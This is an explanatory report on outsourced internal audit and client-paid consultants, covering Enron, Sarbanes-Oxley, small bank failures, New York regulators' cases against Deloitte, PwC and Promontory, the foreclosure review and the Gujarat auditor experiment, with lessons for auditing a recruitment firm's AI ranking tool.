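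## Outsourced internal audit in companies and small banks

At Grenfell Tower, nobody made sure that managers acted on the fire assessor's warnings. Large companies and banks usually assign that follow-up to their internal auditors, who also check the firm's controls for its board. Many firms outsource part of this work. In a 2015 survey reported by the Wisconsin School of Business, one in three internal audit departments worldwide did so, and 56% did in North America.

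### What internal auditors do

Directors get most of their information from managers, who are not impartial judges of their own work. In the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Policy Statement on the Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing* (2003), four US bank regulators set out how internal audit should give directors a second source of information. The auditor first lists the bank's main activities and judges how much risk remains in each after allowing for its controls. The auditor then plans what to check, when and at what cost, and chooses tests for each review. For mortgage lending, an auditor might pick loans from the ledger, look for the signed contracts and confirm that the payments reached the bank. The auditor also keeps records of each test, called working papers, so that someone else can check whether the evidence supports the report.

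Ideally, the head of internal audit answers only to the audit committee (the directors who oversee auditing), including on pay and budget. A head of audit whose pay depends on the finance chief may go easy on the finance department. This independence is hard to copy at a recruitment firm of 30 people, where the founder may be the only director and the auditor would then report to the person whose decisions most need checking.

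A company can employ its own internal auditors, hire an independent firm, or hire the accounting firm that already does its external audit. The last option spares the company from explaining its business to two sets of outsiders. But an external auditor has to decide how far to trust the company's internal audit, so a firm that does both has to judge its own work.

### Enron and the ban on doing both jobs

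Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, hired the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. U.S. Senate investigators interviewed Enron's directors and reported in July 2002 that audit committee members had taken great comfort from this combination, which Enron called "an integrated audit". The audit committee's chairman saw a significant benefit in Andersen's daily involvement and its help designing Enron's most complex deals. Enron had paid Andersen millions of dollars for help with financial structures that the firm's auditors then had to assess. One director had worried that Andersen might be too close to managers, but none expressed concern that it might be auditing its own work.

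The directors did little to find out. The chairman had led the audit committee for more than ten years and rarely spoke to Andersen outside formal meetings. The other members investigators interviewed had never spoken to Andersen outside those meetings. The committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year, but the investigators found that it had not examined the question in depth.

Andersen had a lot to lose by objecting. It kept Enron as a client after a February 2001 meeting where it estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and judged that it could manage the risks of Enron's business practices, according to Fox News (2015).

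The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, bars a public company's external auditor from also doing the company's internal audit (Section 201(a)). The SEC's rules applied the ban from May 2003 and gave existing contracts up to a year longer. Public companies may still outsource internal audit to any other firm.

The ban rests on three principles listed for banks in the Federal Reserve's *Amended Interagency Guidance on the Internal Audit Function and its Outsourcing* (2003). External auditors should not audit their own work, perform management functions or act as the client's advocate. A consultant would breach all three principles by certifying a recruitment firm's ranking tool after designing the firm's checks on it, deciding which vacancies the firm uses it for, and defending it to the attorney general.

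### Did the ban make accounts less reliable?

*Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Prawitt, Sharp and Wood, 2012) tested the assumption behind the ban by comparing companies' risk of having misleading or fraudulent numbers in their financial statements before Sarbanes-Oxley.

An early version of the study covered 166 listed companies between 2000 and 2002, according to the magazine CFO. The researchers used survey data on internal audit from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. They measured risk partly with estimates from the analysis firm Audit Integrity, for example of a company's risk of facing a class-action lawsuit or having to correct its published accounts.

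Companies that gave internal audit work to their external auditor had lower accounting risk than companies that kept the work entirely in-house or gave it to a different outside firm. If doing both jobs had generally corrupted auditors, the companies that used one firm for both should have had the highest risk.

Prawitt and colleagues describe two rival mechanisms. The first is fee dependence, a form of consultant capture that accountants call economic bonding. An auditor who also sells internal audit services to a client risks losing both fees by challenging the client's accounts. Experiments on auditors' pay have tested this mechanism more directly.

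The second mechanism is knowledge spillover. A team that has spent months testing a company's controls knows which offices keep poor records and which managers override the rules. It can focus the external audit on them, whereas a team that comes once a year may spend its time on areas in good order.

Both mechanisms can operate at the same company, and the study measured only their net effect. On average, the knowledge seems to have outweighed the temptation, or at least the temptation did not show up in the risk scores. But Andersen knew Enron well and still failed to stop its managers.

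A study of this size could also miss a rare disaster. Suppose that using one firm for both audits gave a company a one in 200 chance of an Enron-sized collapse during the period. Even if all 166 companies had used this arrangement, there would be a 44% chance that none of them collapsed. The ban might therefore have prevented a few catastrophes while making ordinary accounts slightly worse. The study does not show that it prevented any, but Congress passed the ban after a catastrophe had occurred.

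The companies also chose their own arrangements. Those with clean accounts may have been more willing to have their external auditor do internal audit work, and auditors may have offered it mostly to clients they already considered safe. In either case, the low risk would have existed before the outsourcing. The kind of work also matters. Abbott, Parker and colleagues (2007), in *Corporate governance, audit quality, and the Sarbanes-Oxley act*, distinguished routine internal audit from non-routine work for the same client. A firm that does the routine checks earns a steady fee and comes close to running the controls itself, while a single test of a computer system is over in weeks.

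Richard Chambers, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, told CFO that the research was very narrow, because internal auditors also examine operational, compliance and strategic risks. His members had a stake in the answer, but the objection is a good one for firms that use AI, because a ranking tool that marks down older women would probably not show up in the recruitment firm's accounts.

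The study is a useful warning that separating two jobs has a drawback. It is much weaker evidence about a firm of 30 people, which usually has to choose between an employee and an outsider, because the main result does not show which of those is better. The researchers hoped that internal and external auditors would talk to each other more, which would share some of the knowledge without paying one firm for both jobs. They did not ask Congress to reconsider the ban. A recruitment firm could likewise have its part-time AI officer brief whoever audits the ranking tool.

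### Outsourcing and fraud

Coram, Ferguson and Moroney (2008), in *Internal audit, alternative internal audit structures and the level of misappropriation*, compared in-house and outsourced internal audit more directly by looking at misappropriation of assets, such as the theft of cash or stock. Their fraud figures came from a 2004 survey by the accounting firm KPMG of 491 public and private organisations in Australia and New Zealand. They then sent the respondents a second survey about internal audit.

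Coram and colleagues found that organisations with internal audit were more likely to detect and report fraud than those without it. They also found that organisations that outsourced all of their internal audit were less likely to do so than those that did at least part of it themselves, and concluded that keeping it in-house works better than outsourcing it completely.

However, an organisation can report little fraud either because it misses fraud or because it has little to find. Suppose thefts occur at 40 of 100 organisations with some in-house audit, and at 30 of 100 that outsource all their audit work. If auditors catch half the thefts in each group, the first group reports 20 and the second 15, even though the auditors are equally good. Organisations that outsource all their audit work may well be smaller, with fewer people in a position to steal.

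Still, the result fits the signs from workplace safety that assessments were more thorough when employees took part. It also doesn't count against combining in-house and outsourced work, because the better group included organisations that outsourced some of the work.

External auditors seem to have some confidence in outsourced internal audit. Abdul Wahab, Gist and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Auditing Outsourcing, Nonaudit Services and Audit Fees*, found that Malaysian firms that outsourced internal audit paid lower external audit fees than firms with in-house departments. The difference was larger where the client bought more non-audit services from its external auditor. The researchers suggest that an auditor with this extra income will accept a lower audit fee if it can rely on outsourced internal audit to keep quality high. But the auditor may instead have cut its fee to protect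 its non-audit business, and fees don't measure the quality of either the internal or the external audit.

### What US regulators expect of a small bank

Under the 2003 policy, a bank too small for a full-time auditor can arrange independent reviews of its main controls, as long as the reviewers do not run those controls. If it hires an outside firm, it should appoint a competent employee to oversee that firm. Ideally, this person does not manage the areas under audit and reports directly to the audit committee on audit matters. The directors remain responsible for both the controls and the audit.

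The policy also says that the outside firm should promptly report every weakness to the bank's internal audit manager, and that the two must agree before they withhold a finding from directors and senior management. Neither can therefore hide a problem alone, but they could still agree to hide one. The regulators added that financial size is a poor guide to what directors should hear about, since any breach of the law may matter. Similarly, one unlawful rejection by a ranking tool could matter to a recruitment firm even if it didn't affect profits.

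Before signing, the bank should check the qualifications of the people who will do the work, and it should hear promptly when key staff change. It also needs a plan for continuing the audit if the contract ends suddenly. The regulators listed typical terms for these contracts, and most of those terms would suit an audit of an AI tool.

| Term in a bank's contract | Equivalent for a ranking tool |
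|---|---|
| The scope, frequency and fee, and a process for expanding the work if serious problems appear | How many rankings the auditor tests, and an agreed price for more tests if the first results look bad |
| The bank owns the reports and can see the working papers | The firm owns the report and can see the CVs and rankings behind it |
| Bank examiners have full and timely access to both | The auditor will show both to a regulator that asks |
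| The outside firm makes no management decisions | The auditor does not choose the tool or decide who reaches the shortlist |
| A process decides who pays for damage from errors or negligence | The same, with insurance to back it |

Bank examiners' access to the working papers is probably the most valuable contract term. The regulators told examiners to judge an internal audit on its quality, regardless of who does it, and to consider changing the scope of their own examination if the audit is inadequate. The bank's ratings should reflect what they find. An examiner who follows this policy looks at an outsider's work before relying on it.

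Small private banks can sometimes use the same accounting firm for their internal and external audits. The regulators encouraged them to follow the Sarbanes-Oxley ban but listed circumstances that could justify an exception, such as the high cost of using two firms, a shortage of specialists, or internal audit work that was limited or occasional. A private bank could also qualify if it had few owners and its investors did not rely solely on the audited accounts. The audit committee has to record that it considered the auditor's independence. The regulators allow the exception mostly because of cost, but Prawitt and colleagues' results suggest that it may do less harm than Congress feared.

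More banks can now use the exception. Under the 2003 policy, the ban applied even to private banks if they had at least $500 million in assets, the level at which an external audit became compulsory. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, raised that level to $1 billion on 1 January 2026 through *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*. It estimated that about 780 fewer banks would need an external audit. Those that are not public companies or part of one should also fall outside the ban. Many will probably keep their auditors anyway, since 52% of the banks already exempt in March 2025 still obtained an audit.

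### Three small banks that failed

Inspectors general, who oversee US government agencies from within, review some bank failures to see what the agencies' examiners missed. Their reports on three small banks show how examiners dealt with checking done by others, but only one report identifies outsiders as the internal auditors.

Enloe State Bank, in Texas, failed in 2019. The FDIC's inspector general found that examiners had been slow to recognise how far the president controlled the bank with limited board supervision, according to the inspector general's *In-Depth Review of Pulaski Savings Bank* (2026). The finding does not involve a hired auditor, so it is not evidence for or against outsourcing.

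Washington Federal Bank for Savings, in Chicago, received the highest possible rating at four full examinations between 2011 and 2016. Its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), closed it in December 2017. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Washington Federal Bank for Savings* (2018) put the cost to the deposit insurance fund at $82.6 million, about half the bank's last reported assets. The OCC concluded that employees had committed fraud. One employee admitted to a manager that she and the president had regularly falsified payments on at least 29 loans, worth about $68 million, and had doctored the list of loans before giving it to examiners.

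An external auditor audited the bank's accounts every year from 2011 to 2016 and never reported a problem with the loan list. One examiner told the investigators that examiners relied on these audits to catch such problems, but none of them had looked at the auditor's working papers. Their supervisor said they relied on the bank's internal audit to verify the list. The Treasury OIG did not identify who did the internal audit, so the case is not evidence that an outsourced one failed, but it does show that the regulator relied on an outside firm whose work it had not inspected.

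The bank's other checks were no better. An outside director reviewed the quality of its loans for the audit committee, but he also chaired the committee that approved loans, and he graded five that he had approved himself. An examiner noted that his two roles could create a conflict but judged the review sufficient and did not notice the five loans. The bank's compliance officer had never reviewed lending and claimed to have no access to the information.

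The examiners missed simpler warnings too. The bank claimed that it had never had a credit loss in 103 years, and the examiners counted this in its favour. When they chose loans to review in 2013, the bank told them that borrowers had paid off five of them, and the examiners did not ask for proof. The OCC considered the bank so safe that it sent inexperienced examiners there, and some of them called it a "training" or "practice" bank. The bank's good rating led to lighter checking, which helped it keep the rating.

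In 2017 the bank said borrowers had paid off five of the nine loans in the sample. A new supervisor told the examiners not to leave until they had the documents, and the manager disclosed the fraud during that examination. The supervisor believed earlier examiners would have uncovered it if they had checked the loans the bank said were paid off.

The OCC's *Interagency Policy Statement on Internal Audit and Internal Audit Outsourcing* (2003) covers federal savings associations such as Washington Federal, so examiners were entitled to see internal audit's working papers. Their supervisor said they did review them. But the examiners chose their loan samples from a list the bank supplied and did not test whether the list was complete and accurate.

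An auditor who tests a ranking tool could make the same mistake by letting the recruitment firm choose which applicants' records to send. The firm could then leave out the vacancies where the tool did badly. The auditor should instead take the full log from the vendor's system and compare the number of applicants in it with the number of applications the firm received.

Pulaski Savings Bank was even smaller, with one branch in Chicago and $45.9 million in assets when the state closed it in January 2025. It owed customers at least $20.7 million in deposits that were missing from its main financial system. The FDIC estimated the loss to its insurance fund at $28.4 million, or 62% of the bank's assets.

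Independent public accountants carried out Pulaski's internal audits. The FDIC OIG did not report what they tested, what they found or how much examiners relied on their work. The accountants may have missed the deposits, or their contract may not have covered those deposits, so the failure alone is weak evidence about the quality of their work.

The weakness in the follow-up is much clearer. The chief executive, who was also the finance chief and chief credit officer, oversaw the log of audit issues in 2022. In 2023 the same person was responsible for making sure that the bank dealt with internal audit's concerns, and also prepared the financial statements. The 2003 policy instead recommends an overseer with no managerial responsibility for the areas under audit. When the chief executive was unexpectedly absent during the 2023 examination, the bank could not produce its audit policy or its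 board minutes.

Unlike the examiners at Washington Federal, the examiners at Pulaski had criticized the bank for years. From 2017 they rated its management as deficient or in need of improvement, and they agreed with the bank on three successive plans to correct the problems. In 2022 and 2023 they also warned that it depended too heavily on a few key people. Yet the FDIC did not learn until late December 2024 that the bank's poor oversight had allowed at least $6.9 million in unresolved transactions.

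A very small bank cannot easily find an employee who has no part in the work under audit, but a director could have kept the log of findings and asked the accountants each quarter which were still open. At the recruitment firm, the founder who chose the ranking tool should not be the only person who tracks its faults. The office manager could keep a list of the faults, and the outside auditor could start each visit by retesting those marked as fixed.

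## Consultants and auditors paid by the firms they check

Pulaski's accountants, like most of the outside experts described so far, worked for the firm they were checking. It is usually hard to tell whether this affects the findings, because only the expert and the client see the drafts. In three New York cases, however, investigators obtained the drafts and the emails about them. In Gujarat, India, researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid, and measured the effect on their reports.

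### How a client can influence the findings

Suppose the recruitment firm hires a consultant to check whether its ranking tool is biased. The founder chooses the consultant, agrees the fee, supplies the applicants' records, comments on the draft and decides whether to hire the same person next year. Each step gives the founder some influence, even if they never ask for anything improper.

Letting firms choose their consultants can distort results even if every consultant gives an honest opinion. Suppose half the consultants on the market are strict and would find a serious problem at 60% of firms, while the lenient half would find one at 20%. If firms chose at random, consultants would report problems at 40% of them. If four in five firms chose a lenient consultant, the figure would fall to 28%. Strict consultants would also lose work, so some will leave the market or relax their standards.

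A client's comments on a draft are harder to judge, because clients often know facts that the consultant has got wrong. But a client has little reason to point out mistakes in its favour. If a draft contains two errors in the firm's favour and two against it, the founder will probably correct only the two against it. The report will then be too favourable, even though every correction was accurate.

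The prospect of more work affects small consultancies most directly. A consultant with five clients who each pay the same amount loses a fifth of their income when one leaves. A large consultancy depends less on any single client, but the partner who manages that client's account may depend on it heavily.

Some captured consultants knowingly leave out important problems to please the client. Others believe they are being fair, but they check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, or accept an explanation from a client that they would have questioned from a stranger. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that unconscious bias of this kind is a bigger problem in auditing than corruption. In one experiment they described, professional auditors judged the same ambiguous accounts more favourably when they imagined the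 company had hired them.

Fines and suspensions can deter consultants from deliberately distorting their findings, but they do much less to reduce unnoticed bias, because a consultant who feels impartial doesn't expect to be punished. Reducing that bias means changing who chooses and pays the consultant, or having someone else repeat part of the work.

### Deloitte and the missing recommendation

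Banks around the world send dollar payments through New York, where banks must screen them for people and countries under US sanctions. In the 2000s some foreign banks removed the names of Iranian and other customers from payment messages before sending them, a practice called wire stripping. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks with a state licence, took action against two of these banks and then against three consultancies that had written reports on them.

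The first consultancy was Deloitte's financial advisory unit. The British bank Standard Chartered hired it after agreeing with its New York regulators in 2004 to have an independent consultant review its money-laundering controls. DFS found that Deloitte had removed a recommendation from its final report, mainly because the bank objected, according to Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year*. The recommendation discussed how banks could manipulate payment messages to evade controls on dollar payments, which DFS later charged Standard Chartered with doing from 2001 to 2007.

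A senior Deloitte employee had also emailed the bank two confidential reports about money-laundering issues at other Deloitte clients. An outside AI officer with ten clients could likewise disclose one client's confidential information to another by carelessly attaching the wrong file to an email.

In June 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and not to consult for DFS-regulated institutions for a year. Deloitte stressed that DFS had found no evidence that the firm knew of the bank's alleged violations or helped to conceal them. Deloitte may therefore have thought it was only removing a general remark that a client found unhelpful. That would still be capture, because the client's objection was the main reason for the change.

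### PwC and the reversed warning

The record of changes is much fuller for PwC's work at Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi. It comes from *Defendant Superintendent Maria Vullo's Answer, Defenses, and Counterclaims* (2018), which the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) filed after the bank sued the regulator. The filing is one side's account, but the bank had already admitted in a 2014 settlement that it had misled DFS.

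The bank hired PwC in 2007 to review a year of its dollar payments. On 1 May 2008 the two presented interim results to regulators, who asked whether the bank routinely removed names from messages about Iranian payments. A very senior bank official "emphatically" denied it. On 23 May the bank showed PwC written instructions that told its staff in Tokyo how to remove such names.

PwC added a warning to its draft that it would have used a different approach if it had known about the instructions from the start. At a meeting on 13 June, senior managers from the bank's compliance and legal division demanded that PwC remove it. PwC removed the warning and added a conclusion that the instructions would not have affected the completeness of the data and that its method had been appropriate.

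PwC had also recommended a forensic investigation of the bank's payments. The bank refused, assigned the investigation to its internal auditors and had PwC delete the recommendation from the report. The bank's compliance manager also asked PwC to remove the English translation of the instructions because the wording "might cause unnecessary concern to the regulators". PwC agreed, and it also changed the term "Special Instruction" to "Written Instruction", which lacked the original term's regulatory meaning.

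These changes are hard to explain as unnoticed bias, because PwC's team had recognised the problem and written it down, then replaced that finding with the opposite conclusion. According to Zagaris (2016), a lawyer's account of the New York cases, the director who led PwC's technology team had sent emails showing more concern for the client's satisfaction than for objective inquiry. Nobody at the firm told him this was inappropriate. PwC withheld more than 20% of his pay after DFS's investigation exposed his conduct, according to Banking and Finance Law Daily (2015).

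The bank had a lot to gain from a reassuring report. Regulators had ordered it to improve its controls, and it could not make new acquisitions in the United States until it resolved the order. The regulators lifted the order in late 2008, allowing the bank to buy a $9 billion stake in Morgan Stanley, according to a New York Times report quoted by Posner (2014). They might have lifted it even without a reassuring report, since Morgan Stanley was close to collapse and needed the money.

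DFS later relied on the report to set a penalty. Many of the payment messages from 2002 to 2007 were unavailable, so the bank suggested that DFS estimate the total from the one year PwC had reviewed. Any payments missing from that year would lower the estimate for the other years too. The bank estimated that it had processed about 28,000 payments involving Iran, worth $100 billion, and paid $250 million in June 2013. DFS then learned about the deleted passages, and the bank paid a further $315 million in November 2014.

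PwC paid $25 million in August 2014, and DFS barred the firm's regulatory advisory unit for 24 months from new consulting work at institutions DFS regulates (Bank Systems & Technology, *PwC Faces Suspension, Fine From New York Regulator*). Miles Everson, who led PwC's US advisory business, said the report had disclosed the relevant facts that PwC learned after its search (Business Insurance, *PwC settles with New York regulator over work with Bank of Tokyo*). This is partly right, because the final report did mention written instructions, but it also gave PwC's view that they did not matter.

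### Promontory and softer wording

Standard Chartered's lawyers hired the consultancy Promontory in April 2010 to identify payments that might have breached sanctions. Promontory earned $54.5 million from this project and $12.4 million from other work for the bank between 2007 and 2014. DFS relied partly on Promontory's findings when it settled with the bank for $340 million in 2012.

In August 2015 DFS published a report accusing Promontory of lacking independent judgment. It found that Promontory had changed its reports to "soften" and "tone down" their language, sometimes at the request of the bank or its lawyers and sometimes on its own initiative. Courthouse News' *NY Slams Consultant Over Chartered Scandal* gives examples. In one draft, Promontory wrote that certain transactions should be brought to the authorities' attention. After a lawyer for the bank suggested that a milder version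 would be "slightly less alarming", Promontory wrote instead that the transactions might interest the authorities. A senior analyst wrote that the most important thing was to finish the project "without jeopardizing our relationship" with the bank.

Another exchange shows how hard it can be to tell deliberate distortion from bias. An analyst asked colleagues to change a table's title from "missed terms" to something more "sterile". He later told DFS that by "sterile" he meant more factually accurate. DFS didn't believe him, but people who want a calm report can come to see calm wording as accurate.

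Promontory called the action "regulatory overreach" and said it relied on a handful of emails taken out of context. It had reviewed about 131,000 transactions worth more than $590 billion, and it said DFS's two-year investigation had found no substantive errors. Its lawyer argued that DFS had its own conflict of interest, because its former head, Benjamin Lawsky, had left to start a consulting firm that stood to gain from action against a competitor.

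Compass Lexecon's *NY State Department of Financial Services Investigation of Promontory Financial Group* (2015) summarises the opinion of Daniel Fischel, an expert hired to analyse the case, that consultants commonly interact with their clients and that doing so can improve their independent judgment. Discussing a draft does help a consultant catch mistakes, but it does not justify the softer wording. A regulator uses headings and descriptions to decide which transactions to question, so a report can steer attention away from a problem even if all its numbers are correct.

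Promontory and DFS settled on 18 August 2015, two weeks after DFS published its report. Under their agreement, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015), Promontory paid $15 million and, for six months, accepted no new work that required DFS's permission to see confidential information. It acknowledged that some of its actions had not met DFS's "current" requirements for consultants, which DFS had introduced in 2013, after Promontory finished its reports. Promontory admitted no wrongdoing, and its lawyer told reporters that it would not have settled if the agreement had used the words "independence, integrity and autonomy", as earlier agreements had.

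| Consultant | Client | What changed in the report | Payment | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte (2013) | Standard Chartered | A recommendation about manipulated payment messages disappeared | $10 million | One year |
| PwC (2014) | Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi | A warning about the method became a reassurance | $25 million | 24 months |
| Promontory (2015) | Standard Chartered | Descriptions of possible violations became milder | $15 million | Six months, new work only |

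Promontory's payment was 28% of its revenue from the project. A consultant who saw little chance of such a penalty might still make more money by keeping the client happy, although a suspension also loses the firm further business and damages its reputation.

These three cases cannot show how often consultants soften their reports. DFS investigated them because it already had serious concerns about the banks, and other consultants may have refused similar requests without anyone outside hearing about it.

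### What DFS changed

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) had treated the consultants as independent, although the banks hired and paid them and commented on their drafts. Its 2013 settlement with Deloitte introduced a code of conduct for any consultant a bank engages under a DFS order or agreement. The bank and the consultant must disclose any work the consultant did for the bank in the previous three years. Both must keep a record of recommendations that the bank rejected. The final report must list the bank employees who commented substantively on drafts, and the consultant must tell DFS about any material disagreement. DFS meets the consultant at least monthly and may exclude the bank from these meetings.

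Promontory also agreed to document any change that a client or its lawyers suggest to a report for DFS. With such a record, an examiner could have seen within minutes that PwC had reversed its warning. The recruitment firm could do the same at almost no cost by requiring its consultant to keep every draft and a list of the changes the firm requested. The record would help only if someone other than the founder, such as a large customer or the attorney general, could read it.

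The code makes it harder to hide a client's influence, but the bank still pays the consultant and may find a way to end the relationship. After 2013, Kroll, a consultant approved by the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), monitored Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi. In November 2017 the bank switched from state to federal licences, eight days after applying. DFS alleged that the bank had in effect fired Kroll in the only way it could, by changing regulators. It also alleged that the bank had dismissed its New York compliance chief, who had been the main source of cooperation with the investigation. The bank disputed DFS's account of the switch, and the two sides later settled.

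### The Independent Foreclosure Review

Federal regulators used consultants paid by banks on a much larger scale. In 2010, reports emerged that several mortgage servicers, which collect loan payments and carry out foreclosures, had signed legal documents without checking them. In April 2011 the regulators ordered 14 servicers to hire outside consultants to look for borrowers harmed by errors in foreclosures during 2009 and 2010. About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible for review.

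The servicers proposed the consultants. According to the Federal Reserve, regulators then reviewed each consultant's independence and approved its contract, which had to set out its methods in detail. Regulators dismissed one consultant in May 2012 over concerns about its independence.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Foreclosure Review* (2013) that consultants had more than 800,000 loans to review by December 2012. A loan file could run to over 2,000 pages, and a full review could take 50 hours. Not every file needed a full review, but at an average of ten hours each, 800,000 files would take 8 million hours, or a year's work for more than 4,400 people.

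*G.A.O. Report Sees Deeper Bank Flaws in Foreclosures*, a press report republished by the Office of Congresswoman Maxine Waters, described consultants charging hundreds of millions of dollars in fees while many had barely started on the files. A few banks had completed less than 2% of their reviews. By a Senate hearing in April 2013, the total under discussion was close to $2 billion. Hourly fees give consultants a reason to prolong the work, although the changing instructions and the size of the files could explain much of the cost.

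The regulators wanted to treat borrowers in similar situations alike, but they let each consultant design its own tests. One consultant used about 2,600 questions and another used 16,000. Law firms advising the consultants interpreted the same state laws differently. The regulators kept issuing guidance after the reviews began, so consultants had to retrain staff and redo files.

GAO also found that the consultants sampled loans in different ways. The regulators had told them how precise their samples should be but not what error rate to expect, and eight of the 14 reviews assumed a rate of zero. Some consultants sampled about 100 loans from each category and others about 370. One would look further after finding a single error, another only after finding five.

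These choices could determine whether a borrower received compensation. Suppose servicers had made errors in 1% of the loans in a category. A consultant who sampled 100 loans and required one error before looking further would have a 63% chance of doing so. A consultant who sampled 370 and required five errors would have a 31% chance. If the category held 10,000 loans, about 100 borrowers would have been harmed, and the first consultant would be twice as likely to search for them.

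GAO put much of the blame on the regulators' vague guidance and limited monitoring. The regulators received weekly progress reports but did not systematically compare the consultants' test questions. They also had no objective way to tell when a consultant had found enough of the harmed borrowers. GAO suggested estimating the total number of harmed borrowers from a random sample and comparing it with the number each consultant found. This comparison would also have helped to detect capture, since a lenient consultant would have found far fewer harmed borrowers than the estimate.

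In January 2013 the regulators stopped the reviews at 11 of the 14 servicers, citing the delay in paying borrowers, the payments they expected the reviews to produce and the cost. They replaced the file reviews with payments based on broad categories of borrower, without deciding whether each person had suffered harm. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) gives later totals, from after two more servicers had signed orders and 15 of the 16 had left the file reviews. About 4.4 million borrowers were to share $3.9 billion, an average of $886 each, and servicers promised another $6 billion in help such as loan modifications. The consultants' fees would have increased the cash payments by roughly half.

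The foreclosure review is evidence that regulators cannot rely on outside experts without first agreeing on a common method. It is only weak evidence that consultants favor the firms that pay them, because GAO did not find that consultants had generally skewed their results to please the servicers. In November 2013 the OCC published standards for assessing and overseeing consultants in its enforcement actions, covering their independence, expertise and resources, but banks would still normally choose and pay them.

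### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a test of a more radical change. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and sent the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

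The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half to continue under the old system as a control group. For the rest, they made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool instead of letting plants pay them. The fee was high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
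- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants shortly after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from chimneys, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

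Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired them directly, so they evidently knew how to take an accurate reading. This helps to rule out that the new system simply attracted more honest or skilful people.

In a final survey, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the control plants. If pollution followed a bell curve, this would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The plants that polluted most made the largest reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from accurate reports. The effect is moderate, but it is rare evidence that better checking changed how the audited firms behaved, as well as the paperwork.

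### Readings just under the limit

When auditors in Gujarat reported false readings, they tended to put pollution just below the legal limit, perhaps because a very low figure from a dirty plant would look suspicious.

Suppose the limit is 150 units and ten plants have true readings of 90, 120, 138, 146, 160, 180, 210, 240, 300 and 420. An auditor reports the first four correctly but gives the other six as 140, 141, 143, 144, 147 and 149.

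| | True readings | Reported readings |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 200 | 136 |
| Plants between 135 and 150 | 2 | 8 |
| Plants over the limit | 6 | 0 |

No single report looks odd, since a plant can easily produce a reading of 144. But eight out of ten readings in one narrow band, with none just above it, should make a regulator suspicious. Spotting this pattern requires comparing many reports, so a client that sees only its own audit cannot do it.

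Bunching does not prove fraud, because some managers may run their filters just hard enough to comply. Measuring again can show whether the reported readings were false. If the regulator's engineers revisit two of these ten plants, chosen at random, there is an 87% chance that they will visit at least one with a false reading. Pollution varies from day to day, so one different result might mean little, but a reading of 420 where the auditor reported 149 would be difficult to explain.

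For an AI ranking tool, the equivalent would be a second auditor repeating the first one's tests on the same log of applicants. If the first auditor keeps a complete copy of the log and the vendor can still run the same version of the tool, this should be easier than revisiting a factory, because the log does not change from day to day.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The Gujarat experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment stopped plants from choosing their auditors. Auditors were paid from a central pool, so they no longer depended on the plant for payment, and the higher fee may have let them take measurements they could not afford before. Repeat measurements exposed false reports. Any one of these changes might have produced most of the improvement, or they might have worked only in combination.

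The researchers introduced the bonus for accuracy a year after the other changes, so comparing the two years gives a rough indication of its effect. But by the second year auditors had also learned that the engineers did come back, and the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the bonus.

The difference matters for small firms because the reforms vary greatly in cost and difficulty. A trade association could hire someone to repeat a sample of its members' AI audits without taking over their contracts. That might be enough if repeat tests were the main reason auditors in Gujarat became honest, but it would achieve less if the main reason was that plants stopped choosing and paying the auditors.

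Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, and even close them, and the plants knew this. Truthful reports about a hiring tool would have less effect if nobody with similar power read them. Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment for its auditors in 2015.

### Does a randomly assigned auditor know enough?

A client that chooses its auditor can look for one that understands its business and keep it for years. Random assignment loses some of this knowledge of the client. Prawitt and colleagues' results on internal audit suggest that the loss could matter, although Arthur Andersen knew Enron well and still audited it badly.

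The loss was probably small in Gujarat, because an auditor can measure what comes out of a chimney without knowing much about the plant. An auditor checking a ranking tool needs to know more about the client, including how far down the list its recruiters look.

The scheme could preserve more of this knowledge by drawing auditors only from those with experience of hiring tools and assigning each one to a client for three years. The client could not end or renew the appointment. Suppose an auditor needs 10 hours to learn how a firm works and 20 hours to test its tool. A new auditor every year would need 30 hours, while one who stayed for three years would average about 23 hours a year. A longer term would reduce the average only slightly more, and would give the auditor more time to grow close to the client.

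A briefing from the recruitment firm's own part-time AI officer, who knows the firm well, would also help the auditor. The officer may present the firm in a good light, so the auditor, whose income would not depend on the firm, should also watch the recruiters at work.

### What a central pool would cost

Small firms would have to fund a central pool for AI audits through a fee or levy, unless a government paid. Suppose an audit takes 20 hours at $250 an hour, or $5,000. If a second auditor spends ten hours repeating the tests at one firm in five, that adds an average of $500 per firm. With another $500 per firm for administration, each firm would pay $6,000.

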